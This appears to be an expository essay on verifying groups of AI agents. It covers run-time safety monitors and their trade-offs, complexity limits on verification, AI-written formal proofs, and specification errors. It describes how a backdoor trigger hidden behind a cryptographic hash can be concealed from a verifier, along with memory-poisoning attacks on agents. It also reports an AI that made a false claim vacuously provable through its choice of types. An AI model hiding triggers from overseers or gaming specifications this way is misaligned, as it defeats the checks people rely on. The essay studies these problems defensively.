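These results assume a synchronous bus, on which every message arrives at the next step. Even then, a hundred coding agents could take up to 100 steps to learn of a simultaneous edit, which itself takes only one step. Agents on different companies' servers have no such bus, and a lost message could delay the verdict indefinitely.

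### Stepping in before a violation

A check can prevent a violation only if it runs before the action. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) used a check that tests each message between negotiating language-model agents against the protocol's rules before delivery. With 30 trials per condition, outcomes varied less with the check than without it for both models.

Such a check covers only what the messages reveal. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction whose rules make honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid its true valuation in every trial, and the other in only 3.3 per cent. A monitor cannot detect this difference from the bids because the valuations are private.

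Other monitors try to predict violations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each combination of facts to any other, which gives a Markov chain. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

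The table gives results for simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

With warnings, the agent's unsafe behaviour fell by 65 per cent and it still completed four-fifths as many tasks as it did without them. When it was instead stopped at a threshold of 0.3, it completed about as many tasks as with warnings, but with twice as much unsafe behaviour. The strictest setting made the agent much safer, mainly by preventing it from completing any tasks.

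The predicted probabilities are rough. Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per task, but by their own analysis, certifying the household models to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes between 530 and 100,000. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current facts, not on how the agent got there. In separate tests on a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms. The false-alarm rate on safe runs rose to 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7, the threshold that also gave the longest advance warning, 38.66 seconds.

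These experiments monitored one agent at a time. With five true-or-false facts, which give at most 32 combinations, the monitor took less than 50 milliseconds per decision. Ten agents with five facts each have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so predicting the behaviour of a whole group this way leads to state explosion again.

Blocking bad actions also does not ensure that an agent finds good ones. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, tested run-time enforcement on simulated customer-service tasks from τ-Bench. The checks blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly. The checks did not cause this low rate, since safe completion was close to zero without them too, and both models were small. But they did little to raise it, and they at least doubled token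 use.

Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has independently replicated this result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also tested run-time checks on the related benchmark τ²-bench and found no significant effect.

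## Does worst-case hardness show that large agent systems cannot be verified?

The hardness theorems may seem to put proofs about any large group of agents out of reach. The argument goes like this:

1. Verifying a group of agents is NEXP-hard or undecidable.
2. Problems that hard have no practical algorithm.
3. Real populations of agents are among the hard cases.
4. So nobody can verify them.

Each of the first three statements is true of only some questions or systems, so the conclusion does not follow.

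### What the hardness theorems rule out

The first statement is true only of some questions, such as what a coalition with imperfect information and perfect recall can force, or the highest probability of failure that a team with separate observations can cause. If an engineer has the agents' programs, or wants to check that a safety rule holds whatever the agents do, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

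The results about coalitions and teams rule out a polynomial-time algorithm outright, while PSPACE-hardness does so only if P differs from PSPACE.

NEXP-hardness also implies a lower bound on running time. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problem takes more than 2ⁿ steps but no more than 4ⁿ. Suppose a reduction turns this problem's inputs of length n into agent systems with descriptions of length at most n³. An algorithm that checked every system of length L within 2^(L^0.3) steps would then solve the original problem in about 2^(n^0.9) steps, which is too few. Every correct algorithm therefore takes more than 2^(L^0.3) steps on infinitely many systems.

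That is a theorem, but it implies little about systems with short descriptions. The formula gives fewer than 250 steps for a description of 1,000 symbols and about 10¹⁹ for one of a million symbols. The theorem also doesn't identify which systems are slow to verify or establish whether anyone would build them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theorists have derived much sharper bounds from a conjecture about 3-SAT. An input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses with at most three parts each, such as "p or not q or r", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps.

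In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its own algorithm ten days later. Both count the satisfying assignments, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, and both take about

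2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where c is a constant. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any ε.

The factor shrinks very slowly as n grows. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that achieves 0.69 at every size.

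The actual algorithms are much further from practical use than this suggests. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version of its algorithm with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type Anthropic used gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

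The refutation matters more for theory, because hundreds of published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis, and some of those bounds were false. In the Cluster Editing problem, the task is to turn a network into separate groups, with every pair of nodes in a group linked, by adding or removing at most k links. The hypothesis implied that the running time had to grow exponentially with k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives an algorithm that takes cᵏ steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network, for any c above 1. This needed a new argument, because a faster 3-SAT algorithm helps directly only with problems that can be expressed as a formula whose size is proportional to k.

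Other bounds may still be true. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. A natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables, and the extra log n factor outweighs the new algorithms' savings.

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted conjecture with an older and weaker one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, for every ε above zero, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms do not contradict it. If a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of another problem of size about sᵇ, the hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve that problem in 2^(L^(1/b−ε)) steps, where L is now the length of the instance. Most of the old bounds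 therefore still hold with a slightly smaller exponent, which Brunner and colleagues contrast with a *Wired* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

This applies to neural-network verification. The proof that it is NP-hard builds a network with a few units for each variable and clause, so b is 1. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can check every network with N units in, say, 2^(N^0.99) steps.

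The hardness results for groups of agents do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them. Cook points out that the hypothesis would have implied P ≠ NP, but that its failure does not settle whether P equals NP. That question was still open in December 2026.

### Hard problems and hard systems

A problem can be easy in theory but hard in practice, or the reverse, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity. P could equal NP because of an algorithm too slow to use, and P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers that work well on the problems people care about. The new 3-SAT algorithms overturned a famous conjecture without speeding up any real calculation, and the solvers behind bounded model checking were useful long before those algorithms appeared. An unfavourable complexity class is therefore weak evidence that a particular system cannot be verified in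 practice.

The systems in the hardness proofs are also artificial, such as two agents that receive the digits of a random grid position and have to name matching tiles. But real agents can produce hard cases too. Language-model agents with a command line can run any program, so what a group of them will eventually do can depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation.

A hard case can also be small. Suppose an agent deletes the repository if it reads a 16-character text whose 256-bit cryptographic hash equals a stored number. For most such numbers, no 16-character text has that hash. No known way to check a given number is much better than trying the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible texts one by one. Anyone who wants to hide a trigger from a verifier can build a case like this.

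Engineers can often avoid such cases, because they don't need a verifier that decides every system. They can reject any design they cannot prove safe and build another. Compilers do this when they reject programs that break the language's type rules, including some that would have run correctly. In the hash example, the engineer can let the agent delete files only through a component that blocks any deletion of the repository. The proof then no longer depends on whether the triggering text exists.

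The shared locking order and the strict lock manager work for the same reason. *PerMIT* (2026) applies the idea to the long-term memory of language-model agents, which an attacker may try to corrupt. Its theorems, verified by the proof checker Lean, hold for any agent strategy and any attack. One theorem shows that, under a condition on the transcripts, two runs with different attacks produce identical replies, memory operations and logs of outgoing actions. The proofs cover a store with a single user.

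Only people who control the system can reject its design and ask for a simpler one. Nobody can do this when agents belong to many owners and meet on the open internet. The claim that real populations are hard cases is much more plausible in that setting, although no theorem proves it.

### Proofs written by AI

A verifier also needs only a proof for the system at hand, not an algorithm that finds a proof for every safe system. Any person or program can write the proof, provided that a program can check it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model tries again.

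Results from late 2026 support this view. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from each library's existing fuzz tests, which feed it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 fuzz-test entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq accepted the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

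The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux in place of the real system. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors.

Leip's team, which also worked with AI models, proved a property of a complete x86 program, which is much harder. The standard function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the x86 version the team had to analyse. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the process interferes with it, but outside interference is what needs checking in a group of agents.

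Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code was applied to communication between parties. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that its agents had verified the core protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties, which include authentication, forward secrecy (stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages) and post-compromise security (later messages become secret again after a theft).

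The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports.

Progress is uneven. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents needed 1,595 sessions over 70 days to prove memory safety for 22 functions of one compression library. People kept control of the models and of each function's contract.

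None of these projects verified a large group of interacting agents. The closest results for groups of language-model agents are the protocols TraceFix designed for up to seven agents, and a model checker rather than an AI verified them. Still, the AI-written proofs weaken the inference from "no practical algorithm" to "no proof", because proofs of this size took experts years until recently.

### Safe systems without short proofs

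Even a perfect prover cannot always succeed, because some true statements have no short proof. Such statements arise when the prover must show that no joint policy makes a team fail with probability above p within a given number of steps. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NEXP-complete, so deciding whether none exists is complete for coNEXP, the class of NEXP problems with their "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

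Suppose that every true claim of this kind had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The problem would be in NP, with the proofs as certificates. Because it is complete for coNEXP, all of coNEXP would be inside NP.
2. NP is inside NEXP, so coNEXP would be inside NEXP. Swapping "yes" and "no" in every problem then shows that NEXP would be inside coNEXP.
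3. NEXP would therefore be inside coNEXP, and coNEXP inside NP. But Stephen Cook proved in 1972 that NEXP contains problems that are not in NP.

So some teams stay within their failure bound even though no short, quickly checkable proof of this exists. This result does not depend on any conjecture. Better AI cannot help, because there is no such proof to find.

Longer proofs exist, since one can always go through every joint policy. Length alone need not be a problem when a checker can process millions of lines, but exponential growth in length is. If a proof takes 1,000 lines for ten agents and doubles in length with each additional agent, the proof for fifty agents takes about 10¹⁵ lines.

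When a rule must hold for every number of agents, some true statements have no proof of any length. Suppose Lean, or any other checker that never accepts a false statement, could verify a proof for every system that obeys its rule at all sizes. Two searches run side by side, one trying every possible text as a proof and the other looking for a violation in ever larger groups, would then determine whether any given system obeys its rule. One search would always succeed eventually, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

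Verification is more promising when the agents' programs are known. As with chains of assumptions, every safe system would have a short proof of safety only if NP equals PSPACE, which is unlikely but has not been ruled out. A verifier could also question an untrusted prover, since every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, but as far as anyone knows the prover would still have to do the equivalent of an exponential search.

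Worst-case hardness theorems show that some systems are hard to verify, but not that the systems people want to build are among them. An engineer who believes a design is safe usually has a reason, such as "every agent locks resource A first". If that reason fits in a paragraph, it can often be expanded into a proof of manageable length.

### Saying what the agents must not do

A more practical objection is that a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling" and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise, but academic researchers have reached similar conclusions. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, call specification one of the main remaining challenges, partly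 because developers no longer understand in detail the code AI writes for them.

One danger is that a formal statement can be true for the wrong reason. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI model that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true and has a valid proof. Similarly, "no two agents edit at once" is easy to prove about a model of the system in which, by mistake, no agent ever gets a lock.

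The model of the system can also be wrong. In another of their examples, researchers asked Claude to describe in TLA+ how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement. Claude returned roughly the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored close to 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program.

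Human review does not reliably catch these mistakes. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's designers had accepted. A proof checker cannot catch them either, because a successful check establishes correctness relative to the formal statement, not that the statement preserves what someone intended (*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, 2026).

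Defining what to verify is probably harder for populations of agents than for the mathematics and ordinary software in these examples. Cryptographers spent decades working out what "secret" should mean before anyone could prove that Signal keeps messages secret. Nobody has done the same for most of what people fear from large groups of agents. For example, a rule might forbid selling agents from colluding on prices. Two agents that both charge €10 may have an agreement, or they may simply have the same costs, and the sequence of prices is the same either way. A temporal-logic formula about prices cannot distinguish the two cases, so the model would have to include why each agent chose its price.

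Leip, an optimist, argues that the statements people must review are much shorter than the proofs, and that people can reuse the checker and the processor model for many programs. The Signal project, for example, has about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. But its 26,000 trusted lines are still a lot to read, and a single wrong one could make the result meaningless.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes writing one specification for a whole type of task. In its test, AI translated mathematical code from Rocq to Lean. A single definition of a correct translation covered every file, so the human work stayed constant as the number of files grew. Anthropic's library proofs benefit similarly, because "does not crash" needs little adjustment from one library to the next. Some rules for agents are just as general, including freedom from deadlock, spending limits and bans on certain tools. A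 rule against collusion is less general, because what counts as collusion varies from market to market.

Ding and colleagues used a language model to infer what each function should do from how the rest of the program uses it. In one example, a compiler function rejected some valid C keywords. A specification based on the function's own code would have repeated the mistake, but one based on the code that calls it did not. On programs of up to 143,000 lines, the method found 522 new bugs within two days per program. But it handles only sequential code, and because a language model does the reasoning, it finds bugs without proving that none remain.

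The method starts at the program's entry point and works down from there. The model infers the entry point's purpose from general knowledge. Something similar might work for a team of agents with a common task, with the task serving as the entry point. Agents with different owners have no common task from which to infer the rules, so people have to agree on the rules first.
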